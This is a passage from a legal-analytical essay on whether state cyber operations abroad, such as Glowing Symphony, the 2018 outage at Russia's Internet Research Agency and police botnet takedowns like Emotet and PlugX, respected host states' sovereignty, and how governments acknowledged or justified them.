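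Germany was the main point of contention. Its relations with the United States had already suffered after leaks by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone calls.

In the end, the United States notified about 15 countries and acted in only about five or six. These figures come from unnamed officials, and neither Nakashima nor the released papers identify the countries in either group. The government probably notified every country where it acted, but her report does not establish this.

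The argument also changed the operation. At least one agency issued a formal objection, or "non-concur", which Cyber Command could not resolve and referred to the Secretary of Defense. Committees of cabinet members and their deputies then adjusted the plan. Cyber Command later complained that the delay had prevented it from doing something, now redacted, "as originally designed". The papers do not disclose the substance of the objection, according to Volz (2020) in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, so it may not have been about allies. Former officials told Volz that the agencies had also argued over whether to destroy the group's servers or keep collecting intelligence from them. Frustration with the process helped persuade the Trump administration to loosen the approval rules in 2018.

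The government redacted almost all of the 4 November notification plan, which should have been the best evidence of how Washington saw its obligations to the host countries. Martelle could tell only that each page lists contacts for Israel and the Netherlands. The two countries may have been hosts that Washington was notifying, partners helping with the operation, or both. Vice's *How US Military Hackers Prepared to Hack the Islamic State* reported that planning slides that Motherboard obtained mention a political assessment of "Third Party Host Targets Worldwide", but the assessment itself is missing.

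Even less is known about how the hosts reacted. Chesney (2018), in *Title 10 and Title 50 Issues When Computer Network Operations Impact Third Countries*, relayed a CyberScoop report that Cyber Command had deleted propaganda from a server in Germany. The Germans had apparently received some notice but no request for consent, and "they were not happy about it". This account is second-hand and does not show whether Germany complained that the operation was unlawful or only that it was discourteous. Neither Nakashima nor Volz reported a public protest by any host.

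US allies may have carried out part of the operation. While it was under way, Cyber Command's teams proposed passing details of certain targets to allies "to take for action", according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, later said it had run its own campaign against Islamic State. If an ally removed material from a server on its own territory, there was no foreign intrusion, but removing it from a server in another country would have raised the same legal problem as if the United States had done so.

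### Does self-defence reach a friendly country?

The United States had a legal basis for its wider war. In Iraq, it had the government's consent. For Syria, it claimed self-defence in an Article 51 letter to the United Nations in September 2014. It argued that Iraq was under attack from Islamic State bases in Syria and had asked for help, and that the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to deal with the bases itself.

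Many states and lawyers reject the "unwilling or unable" test. Even those who accept it would struggle to apply it to Germany, which has police and courts that can order a hosting company to take a server offline. Other countries on the list may have been less capable, and some presumably didn't know that Islamic State was using servers there. But a government can't be unwilling to act against a server it doesn't know about, and telling it about the server would be the obvious way to find out whether it is able to act. The test therefore comes close to legally requiring the US to notify host governments, which the Pentagon didn't want to do.

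The Pentagon could answer that the operation needed secrecy and simultaneous action in several countries, which even a willing host could not provide. This argument has some merit, because self-defence does not oblige a state to rely on measures that would fail. But if "unable" means "unable to act as quickly and quietly as Cyber Command", then every country is unable, and the test no longer protects any of them. Doubts about how long the effects lasted also make it harder to argue that deleting videos from a server in an allied country was necessary for self-defence.

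The war with Islamic State did not give the United States a right to attack the group wherever it operated, either. The law of armed conflict determines what a military may attack and how. During the planning, a targeting board confirmed that Islamic State was a valid military target under that law, but this did not settle on whose territory the United States could attack it. For example, a soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter in Mosul may not follow him to Munich and shoot him there without Germany's permission.

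The United States does not seem to have extended its self-defence claim to servers in other countries. No Article 51 letter making that claim is publicly known. The lack of a known letter carries less weight than the missing report did in *Nicaragua*, because the United States may have thought that it was not using force and so had nothing to report.

That would have been a reasonable view. American military doctrine classes cyber effects as a form of fire support, alongside artillery, but that label does not determine what counts as force under the Charter. Changing a password and deleting a video injure nobody and break no equipment, so they do not meet the minimum test that the *Tallinn Manual* experts applied to Stuxnet. The principle of non-intervention prohibits coercing a state over its own policies, and the deletions did not coerce Germany or any other host in that way. The operation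 may still have infringed the host's sovereignty. On one view, called sovereignty as a rule here, entering or affecting another state's systems without its consent can break international law by itself.

Gary Corn, then Cyber Command's staff judge advocate, and Robert Taylor, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, took the opposite view. Writing in a personal capacity in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), they discussed Islamic State servers in countries away from the fighting. They described such servers as "not subject to any preexisting authority to use force" and argued, without relying on self-defence, that no such authority was necessary.

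They started from the *Lotus* case, which they read as allowing states to do whatever no treaty or custom forbids. They found too little state practice and *opinio juris* to show that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations below the thresholds of force and coercive intervention. They pointed out that states apply sovereignty differently in different domains: a foreign aircraft needs consent to enter a country's airspace, a foreign ship may often pass through its coastal waters without consent, and a satellite may cross overhead freely. They also argued that international law does not prohibit spying, even though it too involves entering another country without permission. They concluded that a state may act against terrorists' accounts and facilities abroad if the effects on other users are minimal, and that asking the host state for consent is then a policy choice, not a duty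 under customary law.

The comparison with spying is the weakest part of this argument. States may tolerate foreign agents who copy files without tolerating foreign soldiers who delete them. The comparison with air, sea and space shows that states can agree on a looser rule for a particular domain, but they reached those arrangements over time and mostly in public, and had reached none for cyberspace. Corn and Taylor had a stronger argument about the court cases that supporters of a sovereignty rule cite. Those cases involved troops, occupied land or violence, so they are poor analogies for a remote deletion.

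They objected on practical grounds that a consent rule could hand the initiative to the terrorists. That may be true, and it gives states a reason to want a permissive rule, but their case needed evidence that states had accepted one.

### Egan's speech

The official American position was more cautious. On 10 November 2016, two days after the authorization and within days of the launch, the State Department's Legal Adviser, Brian Egan, spoke at Berkeley's law school. Egan (2016), in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace*, said that remote operations on computers in another state's territory "do not constitute a per se violation of international law". He thought this was clearest where an operation had minimal or no effects there.

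That sentence sounds like a defence of Glowing Symphony only when taken alone, because Egan went on to say that an operation without the host's consent could violate international law in some circumstances, even if it fell short of force. Government lawyers were still studying exactly when it would violate the host's sovereignty, and he expected the practice and *opinio juris* of states to settle the matter. He rejected an absolute ban but left open whether a narrower one existed.

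Egan quoted Carter's statement to Congress in April 2016 that the war on Islamic State was Cyber Command's first major combat operation, and he explained how the law of armed conflict applied to it. He then said that other legal principles also mattered to cyber operations during an armed conflict, and he moved directly to sovereignty. So by the American government's account, being at war with the group did not make the host state's rights irrelevant. To support the point, Egan quoted a 2011 speech in which John Brennan had said that respect for sovereignty placed important limits on unilateral action abroad. In the autumn of 2016 Brennan, by then head of the CIA, was arguing that allies should be notified.

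Corn and Taylor cited Egan's remark that the design of the internet "may lead to some encroachment on other sovereign jurisdictions" as part of their argument that the law does not prevent such encroachment. This stretched his meaning, because he made the remark in a speech while explaining why the law was difficult.

The other excuses Egan described would not have helped much. Germany had committed no breach that could justify countermeasures, and a plea of necessity would have been hard to defend because the US government had spent weeks discussing whether to contact the hosts.

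The speech has real but limited value as evidence of custom. It was a considered public statement by a senior government lawyer, and CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2016)* records it as the official US view. A few days later, in Just Security's *US Transparency Regarding International Law in Cyberspace*, Michael Schmitt praised its call for states to be open about their legal views. But Egan did not mention Glowing Symphony or the deletion of files in allied countries. The operation stayed secret until May 2017, so his listeners could not have taken the speech as a justification for it, and there is no evidence that he meant it as one.

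When American officials eventually discussed the operation openly, they no longer talked about law. General Paul Nakasone, who commanded the task force at the launch and later led Cyber Command, told NPR in 2019 about the success of the first hour and described the operation as an example of "being able to impact infrastructure worldwide". He named no host country and cited no legal rule. This puts Glowing Symphony on step five of the scale, acknowledgement without a legal claim. Even that rating is generous where third countries are concerned, because almost all the evidence of which governments Washington notified, and how many, comes from anonymous officials.

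The released papers include a one-sentence legal opinion stating that there is no legal objection. It appears in U.S. Cyber Command's *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, a briefing on possible courses of action. The government redacted whatever reasoning followed. The lawyers may have believed that sovereignty was no obstacle or that the hosts would consent, or they may have considered mainly American law.

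Chesney's article suggests that the lawyers were involved partly because the Pentagon has a general policy of complying with international law. An intelligence agency carrying out a covert action must obey the US Constitution and American statutes, but has no equivalent statutory duty to follow international law. A government that finds the legal questions awkward can therefore give such an operation to an intelligence agency, and the public is then even less likely to hear a justification.

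### Courtesy, consent or duty

Notifying a host state could mean three different things in law. If the United States asked for permission and the host state gave it, the operation there was lawful and is no evidence of a wider right to act without consent. If the United States gave notice because it believed the law required it, the notice is evidence of a duty to notify. If it was only being polite to an ally, the notice has no legal significance.

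The reported arguments mostly suggest that the United States gave notice as a courtesy. Those in favour of notice talked about relationships and cooperation, and nobody in Nakashima's account argued that international law required it or proposed giving the hosts a veto. The Pentagon's "existing authority" presumably came from American law, which does not determine what the United States owed Germany. Germany reportedly received notice but no request for consent, which is consistent with this reading, as is Corn and Taylor's view that consent was optional.

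The numbers are less helpful in showing whether the United States believed it had a duty to notify. A government that believed this would have told every country in which it acted. Telling 15 countries before acting in five or six is consistent with that belief, but equally consistent with telling the allies whose anger would have done the most harm. Some of the 15 may also have consented privately, or the lawyers may have had no objection only because a notification plan was in place. The pages that could settle these questions are redacted.

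Notice affects how to interpret a host's silence. A government that knew about the operation in advance could have reacted, so its failure to object would have some significance, unless it had privately agreed. Germany apparently did object, so its public silence does not count as acceptance. The 20 or so listed countries that received no notice could not protest in 2016 against an operation they knew nothing about, and they could not learn from the 2017 press reports whether American hackers had entered servers on their territory.

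## The 2018 US disruption of Russia's Internet Research Agency

Two years after Glowing Symphony, US Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg while Americans voted in the congressional elections of 6 November 2018. This time the main target was in the adversary's own country, so there was little public discussion of whether to warn allies. Official acknowledgement also went further than it had for Stuxnet, because President Trump eventually confirmed the operation, though he gave political rather than legal reasons for it.

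The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company usually called a troll farm. From 2014 its employees posed as Americans on social media and stirred up arguments about race, sexual identity and guns. A grand jury indicted the company in February 2018 as part of Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Prosecutors said that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled it, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Disrupted Russian Trolls on Day of November Election* (2019). Russian media called him "Putin's cook" because his catering firm had organised banquets for the president. Prigozhin denied any connection to the company at the time.

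### What Cyber Command did

The Washington Post first reported the operation on 26 February 2019, in an article that the Los Angeles Times (2019) also printed. Unnamed officials said that Cyber Command had blocked the Internet Research Agency's internet access on election day and for "a day or so afterward", to stop it from casting doubt on the results during the count. *Trump approved operation that disabled Russian troll farm during 2018 midterms* (Kube and Dilanian, 2019) reported that the outage began hours before the vote and lasted a few days after it. The trolls complained to their IT staff. No official has publicly explained how Cyber Command blocked the access.

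The outage was part of a wider campaign, code-named Synthetic Theology. From October, American operatives sent emails, texts and pop-up messages to the trolls and to hackers in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The operatives told them that the Americans knew their real names and that they should not interfere in other nations' affairs. Some managers at the company were worried enough to look for an insider who might have leaked staff details.

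Pentagon officials called the operation a success. Senator Mike Rounds said that without Cyber Command's efforts there "would have been some very serious cyber incursions". American intelligence agencies saw less interference than in 2016, but the outage may not have been the reason. *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency* (Buchanan, 2019) gives three possible explanations. Cyber Command may have stopped a planned Russian campaign that relied only on this company. It may have blocked a broader planned campaign, partly through operations that are still secret. Or Russia may have mostly stayed out of the election, perhaps to save its effort for 2020.

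Buchanan thought there was not enough public evidence to choose between them. There is slight support for the third, because the Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, was already describing a Russian messaging campaign in August, and officials had concluded that it was less aggressive than the one in 2016. Buchanan also doubted Rounds's claim, because hackers who wanted to break into election systems would almost certainly have done so months before the vote.

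Other sceptics doubted that the outage would deter anyone. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University, who had not been briefed on the details, told the Post that such an operation would be "more of a pinprick". The New York Times' *Trump Claims Credit for 2018 Cyberattack on Russia* (2020) called it "not especially sophisticated" and suggested that it was briefly effective at best. But one defence official had told the Post that the aim was partly to "inject a little friction", and frustrating the trolls for a few days was enough to achieve that.

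### The account from St Petersburg

Within two days of the Post's report, the Federal News Agency (FAN) said that the attack had hit its servers, not those of the Internet Research Agency, according to Kravchenko (2019), in *Russian News Outlet Says It Was Hit by U.S. Military Cyberattack*. FAN is a St Petersburg news site that journalists and American officials have linked to Prigozhin. It denied any link to the troll farm but admitted that the two had worked in the same building in 2014 and 2015.

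FAN said that at about 22:00 Moscow time on 5 November, the attackers destroyed an office server's drive controller and disabled two of the server's four hard drives. It said they also erased servers it rented in Sweden and Estonia, which held material for USA Really, an English-language site. The attackers got in through an infected iPhone that an employee had connected to a work computer, according to Meduza's *News agency tied to Russia's 'troll factory' says it was targeted* (2019). FAN still called the attack a "complete failure" because its own site and USA Really had stayed online.

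The time is plausible. When it was 22:00 in Moscow it was 14:00 in Washington on the day before the election, which fits Kube and Dilanian's report that the operation began hours before the vote. (Kravchenko's article gives the date as 5 February, presumably by mistake.)

FAN's technical account is harder to accept. *Target confirming an offensive cyber operation* (Olejnik, 2019), a security researcher's review of the announcement, found no way to verify how the attackers got in. FAN had published neither the malicious software nor the infected document from an earlier, failed attempt. Olejnik found FAN's claims about hidden Windows features suspicious, but noted that the iPhone model did have exploitable flaws. He thought that wiping the drives would have caused some disruption, probably temporary. FAN's evidence that the US military was responsible was also weak. FAN pointed to internet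 addresses belonging to American companies, including Amazon, but conceded that hackers commonly use Amazon's servers to hide their location.

The operation probably did delete data somewhere. Global Voices (2019) reported that BBC Russian's own sources inside the troll farm said the operation had "wiped out the servers" of its American department. FAN described a different victim but the same kind of damage, which goes beyond the loss of internet access that American officials mentioned. FAN is the only source for the claims about the ruined controller and the servers in Sweden and Estonia, and it had an interest in looking both persecuted and unharmed.

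Those two unproven claims would matter most legally. If the code destroyed hardware, the operation would meet the minimum test of physical damage that the *Tallinn Manual* experts applied to Stuxnet, though on a tiny scale. If it erased servers in Sweden and Estonia, the United States again acted inside friendly countries, and Russia's conduct would not have excused that. No American official has confirmed either claim, and the press reports mention no reaction from the Swedish or Estonian governments.

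### From "we do not discuss" to "Correct"

The American government acknowledged the operation in stages over about 17 months. The first stage was at most a faint hint. In mid-February 2019, before the Post's report, senators at a public hearing indirectly credited General Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, for the smooth election. According to eWeek (2019), he declined the credit and said only that protecting the vote had been his organisations' top priority.

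Anonymous officials made the operation widely known when they spoke to the Post two weeks later, but, like the participants who described Stuxnet, they did not speak for the state. Officially, the United States was on step three. A Cyber Command spokesman told NBC, "We do not discuss classified cyberspace planning and operations", and added that the command would keep defending American elections.

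The government moved to step four in June 2019, when Fox News asked President Trump about a report that he had personally authorised the attack. He replied that he would rather not say, but "you can believe that the whole thing happened" (CNN, *Trump confirms US conducted cyberattack against Russia in 2018*, 2020). A month earlier, a journalist had asked Cyber Command for records of the campaign (Bing, *Cyber Command 2018 Operation "Synthetic Theology"*, 2019). Cyber Command replied that it had found relevant documents, which comes close to conceding that the campaign took place, and eventually referred them to another agency.

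The fifth step came in July 2020, when Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen asked Trump whether he had launched the attack and Trump answered "Correct". Until then, neither the White House nor the Pentagon had publicly confirmed the operation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump confirms cyberattack on Russian trolls to deter them during 2018 midterms* (2020). Thiessen wrote that senior officials also confirmed it to him.

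As head of state, Trump settled with a one-word answer in an interview that the United States had carried out the operation, though this was not the kind of considered statement that the International Law Commission values most. He did not say what Cyber Command had damaged, how long the outage lasted or whether it reached machines outside Russia. He made no legal claim in giving his reasons, which were that he had acted where President Obama had not, that "we stopped it" and that nobody had been tougher on Russia.

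### Moscow's response

On 27 February 2019, the day after the Post's story, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he did not know whether the report was trustworthy. TASS (2019), a Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying that "a huge number" of cyber attacks on Russian organisations came from American territory, though he would not say who was behind them. He also defended a bill for a "sovereign internet", which would give the Russian state more control over traffic crossing its borders. In TASS's account, he called the threats illegitimate but named no rule that the United States had broken.

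Nobody has shown that the bill was a response to the outage. Its sponsors introduced it in December 2018, before the operation became public, and their explanatory paper cited the "aggressive nature" of the American National Cyber Strategy as the reason for it. But the Post's report gave supporters a new argument. Global Voices concluded that the operation had deterred little and had helped the case for tighter control of the Russian internet.

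No formal Russian protest over the operation is publicly known. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Internet Research Agency* (2019), an entry in a database of cyber incidents, lists the victim government's reaction as "Unknown". When Trump confirmed the attack in 2020, the Russian embassy in Washington did not reply to the Post's request for comment. Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, July 10-17, 2020* (2020), a news digest, records his confirmation but no Russian response.

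Moscow had reasons for restraint even if it considered the operation unlawful. A loud protest would have drawn attention to a company whose work the Russian state disowned. Russia was also sponsoring a United Nations text, quoted by Olejnik, under which states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts and an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government. Peskov's refusal to say who was behind the attacks from American territory fits that position, and a protest based on anonymous officials in a newspaper would have contradicted it.

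That second reason no longer applied once Trump confirmed the attack. From July 2020, Russia's silence came closer to meeting the International Law Commission's conditions than Iran's did after Stuxnet, because Russia knew who had acted and the operation had taken effect on its soil. But the United States had still not claimed a right to carry it out, so there was no claim for Russia to accept.

Russia has responded more formally on other occasions. In June 2022, after Nakasone said that American military hackers had conducted operations in support of Ukraine, the foreign ministry warned that "aggressive actions" would not go unanswered. The Record's *Russia warns of a military clash if it's hit by US cyberattacks* reports that the ministry promised its response would follow Russian legislation and international law. Russia may have been more formal because it was by then at war and far more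 was at stake than when a troll farm lost its internet connection.

### Permission from Washington

The operation had a basis in American law. It was the first use of powers that Cyber Command received in 2018, when the US government loosened the approval rules.

Two changes made it easier for the US military to carry out cyber operations abroad. In August 2018 Trump signed a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which gave Cyber Command more freedom to act abroad without going through the old approval process. It covered operations below the level of armed conflict, meaning those that cause no death, significant damage or destruction. In the defence authorisation act for the 2019 financial year, Congress also classed clandestine cyber operations below that threshold as "traditional military activity". This exempts them from the stricter rules on presidential approval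 and reporting to Congress that govern covert action.

Trump may still have approved this operation himself. An official with direct knowledge told Kube and Dilanian that he had signed off on the specific strike, although The New York Times wrote in 2020 that until Trump's interview there had been no evidence that he ordered it or knew of it in advance. Under international law, an operation by a country's armed forces is an act of that country whoever approved it.

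The strategy behind these changes was called "defend forward". Under its 2015 strategy, the Defense Department was to try network defence and law enforcement before attacking anything. In the 2018 version, the department said it would "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even where that activity fell below the level of armed conflict. As Michael Schmitt pointed out in Just Security's *The Defense Department's Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace* (2020), the source is usually a computer in another country, so defending forward means entering foreign networks without their governments' consent.

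None of this explained to other states why the United States thought it was entitled to disrupt the agency. An American president and Congress can decide which American officials may act and who must approve, but they cannot release the United States from its obligations to Russia under international law. The memorandum was secret, so any claim it contained about international law was not made to other governments. Schmitt noted that the published strategy papers did not discuss specific rules of international law. The White House's National Cyber Strategy did promise to impose consequences on attackers "consistent with our obligations and commitments", but it named no rule for another state to accept or reject. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice treated similar American explanations as statements of policy, and "defend forward" is also a statement of policy.

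### Was it a countermeasure?

Consent and self-defence are easy to rule out as legal bases. Russia did not consent to the operation. (Cyber Command also sent teams to Montenegro, Macedonia and Ukraine that autumn to help defend their networks, presumably with those governments' agreement.) Self-defence requires an armed attack, and fake social media accounts had caused no injuries or physical damage.

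Necessity is a slightly stronger justification, since a fair election is surely an essential interest. But Olejnik observed that no information about an imminent threat in November 2018 had emerged, and the outage was not the only way to protect the election. Social media companies could have removed accounts, and election officials could have rebutted false claims about the count.

The most natural justification is that the operation was a countermeasure, and the anonymous officials sometimes sounded as if they had this in mind. One told the Post that the United States was "pushing back in the same way that the adversary has for years". To make this a legal argument, the United States would first have had to show that Russia had broken a rule of international law.

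The obvious candidate is non-intervention. States may decide freely how to run their elections, and Egan had said in 2016 that tampering with another country's results or interfering with its ability to hold a vote would be a clear violation. Most of what the troll farm did was persuasion under a false name, which is deceitful but not plainly coercive. It came closer to coercion when, as a study for the Senate Intelligence Committee found, its trolls urged African Americans to boycott the 2016 election or to follow the wrong voting procedures. The Dutch government defines coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily, and misleading individual voters hardly meets that test. Australia's definition would be easier to satisfy because it covers depriving a state of control over matters that are its own to govern.

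Russia's hacking would have been a stronger basis for a countermeasure than its trolling. The Hill's *Trump confirms 2018 US cyberattack on Russian troll farm* (2020) summarises findings by Mueller and the Senate committee that Russian agents had targeted election infrastructure in all 50 states and got into voter registration databases in Illinois and Florida. There is no evidence that they changed any votes. A countermeasure need not target the people who committed the breach, so the United States could in principle have taken the trolls offline in response to the hacking, but it would have had to say that the hacking was its reason.

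Second, the United States would have had to show that Russia was responsible. This is simple for the GRU, which is part of the Russian state, but much harder for a private company. *Nicaragua* is again an awkward precedent for Washington. The judges held that financing, training and arming the contras did not by itself make the United States responsible for the contras' own violations. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations concerned. American officials said that the troll farm worked on behalf of the Kremlin, and StopFake, a fact-checking site, pointed to government contracts with Prigozhin's companies and to the troll farm's support for Russian foreign policy. Contracts and shared aims suggest a close relationship but do not prove that the state gave the orders. If American intelligence agencies had proof, they did not publish it.

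The United States could have avoided this problem by arguing that Russia had wrongly allowed the company to operate from its territory. But that argument depends on states having a duty to prevent such misuse of their territory, and Schmitt noted in 2020 that the Pentagon had not yet taken a position on whether that duty applies in cyberspace.

The timing also makes the outage hard to justify as a countermeasure. A countermeasure responds to a breach that has already happened, but officials told the Post that the outage was meant to prevent a disinformation campaign that had not yet begun. The United States could best have answered that the messaging Coats described in August was part of one continuing violation. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that countermeasures are unavailable when the victim cannot tell in time whether an act is unlawful or which state is behind it.

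The remaining conditions would have been easier to meet. A few days without internet was a mild response to years of interference, and the effect was easily reversed, unless FAN was right that servers were wiped. An injured state should generally call on the other state to stop before responding. Obama had personally warned Putin in September 2016, and Britain, France and the Netherlands do not require notice in every case. The October messages would have been weaker evidence of notice because they went to individual trolls and hackers, not to the Russian government.

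The United States could instead have argued that it had broken no rule and so needed no excuse. This would have been the simplest argument and the most consistent with its doubts about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The outage was not a use of force, and it is hard to see how it coerced Russia over anything Russia was entitled to decide, because a state has no right to meddle in another state's election. But France holds that causing effects on another state's territory can violate that state's sovereignty, and on that view the operation did need an excuse.

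But the more loosely the United States interpreted international law to permit its own cyber operations, the harder it became to argue that Russia's trolls had broken that law. By saying nothing, the government avoided the glass house dilemma of choosing between defending its own operations and condemning Russia's.

### The price of saying nothing

The operation gave the United States a good opportunity to make a legal claim. The provocation was well documented, the harm to Russia was slight, and few governments would have sympathized much with a troll farm. If the United States had called the operation a countermeasure against unlawful intervention, it would have had to say which Russian acts were unlawful, and other states worried about their own elections could have agreed or objected. Their responses would have helped settle whether covert trolling breaks international law.

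A claim of that kind would also have limited the precedent by tying the operation to a Russian breach and the scale of that breach. Without one, a government that dislikes an American broadcaster's coverage of its elections could cut the broadcaster's connection for a few days and cite 2018 as precedent. FAN was already presenting itself as a news outlet in that position. It claimed that Cyber Command's real purpose was to stop its staff from examining how fair American elections were, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Troll Farm* (2019).

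The operation's planners may not have thought they were giving anything up. Publishing proof of Russian control could have exposed American intelligence sources, and a strict rule against foreign influence would have bound the United States too. Buchanan argued that the operation was meant to deny Russia one option for a couple of days and had little to do with building shared rules. Others hoped it would send a lasting signal, but WIRED's *US Hackers' Strike on Russian Trolls Sends a Message* (2019) asked what the message was, a question that naming a rule would have answered.

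The 2018 operation has since become harder to defend as a countermeasure, because Trump, who ordered it, has expressed doubt that Russia interfered in 2016. In the same interview in which he confirmed the attack, he said of the interference, "Whether or not it was so or not, who knows?" More recently, according to TASS, Russia's foreign ministry has cited statements by the CIA and by Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, as confirmation that the whole case was a "fraud".

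## Police takedowns that reach computers in other countries

Police forces have altered or deleted software on hundreds of thousands of foreign computers. Their targets are botnets, networks of computers that criminals or spies have hijacked, usually without the owners noticing. The police announced these operations in press releases, giving figures and thanking their partners, whereas the US government took 17 months to admit that it had cut off one Russian troll farm.

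### How a removal command works

The malware on a hijacked computer regularly contacts a command-and-control server for instructions and carries them out. Whoever controls that server can control every machine that connects to it, so criminals try to hide it. *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), an FBI agent's sworn request to a court, describes how the criminals behind the Emotet botnet did this. They rented the servers in the network's two upper tiers, while the bottom tier consisted of hacked web servers whose owners were apparently unaware of this. About every 15 minutes, each infected computer tried dozens of bottom-tier addresses in turn, and those servers relayed encrypted messages to the control panels at the top.

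Police who seize a server near the top of a botnet can let the infected machines keep connecting to it and record their addresses, which changes nothing on computers abroad. They can also send the machines new settings that stop the malware from reaching its operators, or order the malware to delete itself. The last two are disruptive operations because they alter or delete data on computers in other countries, even though the officers stay in their own country.

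### Retadup and Emotet

In March 2019 the antivirus company Avast asked the French gendarmerie for help against Retadup, a botnet whose communications had a design flaw. In July the gendarmes took over the control server and replaced it with one that sent a removal command to each infected machine that connected. The operation neutralised more than 850,000 infections, according to Security Affairs' *French Police remotely disinfected 850,000 PCs from RETADUP bot*. Avast said most of the control infrastructure was in France but most of the victims were in Spanish-speaking Latin America. French officers therefore deleted software from several hundred thousand computers on another continent. No Latin American government is known to have agreed beforehand or complained afterwards.

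The operation against the Emotet malware involved more countries and had two stages. In January 2021, police took control of Emotet's servers in several countries at once. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) named eight participating countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine. Police then replaced a file on one of the servers, and infected computers downloaded it as if it were a routine Emotet update. The new file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced the criminals' list of servers with a list of police servers. Investigators had counted about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide between April 2020 and January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. In a statement quoted by Vumetric's *International Action Targets Emotet Crimeware* (2021), the Dutch police said openly, "All infected computer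 systems will automatically retrieve the update there".

In the second stage, a command in the police file was set to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. In SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, had led this stage and that Europol was not involved. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of affected computers at roughly one million. The command deleted only Emotet's background services and the entry that started it automatically. It left other files alone, including any further malware that Emotet had installed.

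The police had permission for part of this. In a talk for the Frankfurt prosecutors who ran the German case, Bertram said the case began with a server in Brazil and described requests to the participating countries for mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state's authorities act for another's. The control servers were therefore in countries whose police had agreed to help. The infected computers were in many more countries. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the FBI told authorities in more than 50 countries that hosting companies there had hundreds of compromised addresses. The department did not describe this warning as a request to change the software on the hacked machines.

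Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had exceeded its powers under German law. The federal government has since proposed clearer powers in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill it sent to parliament that June. The bill would let federal police read, delete or alter the data behind a cyber attack without the knowledge of the people affected. They would need a court order to break into a private system in a way that let them collect data from it. The article on the Federal Police, whose role parallels the BKA's, neither mentions nor excludes computers outside Germany.

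### PlugX and the offer to each country

The clean-up of PlugX was much more careful about national borders. PlugX is spyware, and one version spreads by copying itself onto USB drives. American prosecutors say that the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop that version. By September 2023 the control server was no longer responding, and the French security company Sekoia acquired its internet address for seven dollars. Infected machines immediately began connecting to it. Aimé and Meslay (2024), the two Sekoia researchers responsible, reported in their talk *Unplugging PlugX* that they counted connections from 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses connecting on any one day.

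Aimé and Meslay found that the server could make PlugX delete itself by sending the same reply to every infected machine. A second method could also clean plugged-in USB drives, but it rearranged their folders, and they considered it very intrusive. Sekoia could have started deleting the malware everywhere at once, but decided not to, citing legal complications, and instead proposed what it called "sovereign disinfection". The Stack reported that Sekoia invited national authorities to get in touch "if they wished to disinfect systems within their countries".

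French prosecutors and gendarmes took up the proposal on 18 July 2024 and offered the tool to other countries through Europol. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes how it worked. A participating country logged in to a website, looked at the infections on its territory and chose which networks or addresses to clean. The server sent the removal code only to machines that matched the choice. So the PlugX effort did ask each country for agreement, and the national authorities even started the cleaning themselves. (Nobody asked the owners of the computers.)

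Seeking countries' agreement limited the reach of the PlugX clean-up. Of the 34 countries that asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in cleaning and ten carried it out. The campaign reached 5,539 addresses, a small fraction of those that contacted the server each day. Sekoia told The Hacker News (2024) that the countries requesting the clean-up were not the most infected ones, and that some had listed only particular networks. Nigeria, India, China and Iran had the most infections, according to SoS-VO's *Researchers Sinkhole PlugX Malware Server With 2.5 Million Unique IPs*. The Retadup operation, in which nobody is known to have asked other countries for agreement, removed more than 150 times as many infections.

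France sought consent in 2024 for something it had apparently done without consent in 2019. This is only weak evidence that French authorities had come to think the law required consent. The idea of seeking consent came from a company, whose beliefs do not count as a state's, and the "legal complications" could have arisen under ordinary computer-crime law. Infosecurity Magazine credited the involvement of police and judges with keeping the campaign within international law, but did not name a rule. France also had a political reason to be careful, since deleting a Chinese state tool from computers in China would have been more provocative than removing a criminal's worm from computers in Peru.

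### What American warrants cover

The United States joined the PlugX clean-up under its own court orders. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August and the end of 2024 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the French-held server first requested each infected machine's internet address, then sent the delete command only to machines with addresses in the United States. The method was imperfect because, as the FBI conceded, an address shows a computer's location only "within limits". The address request also seems to have gone to infected machines everywhere, though it deleted nothing.

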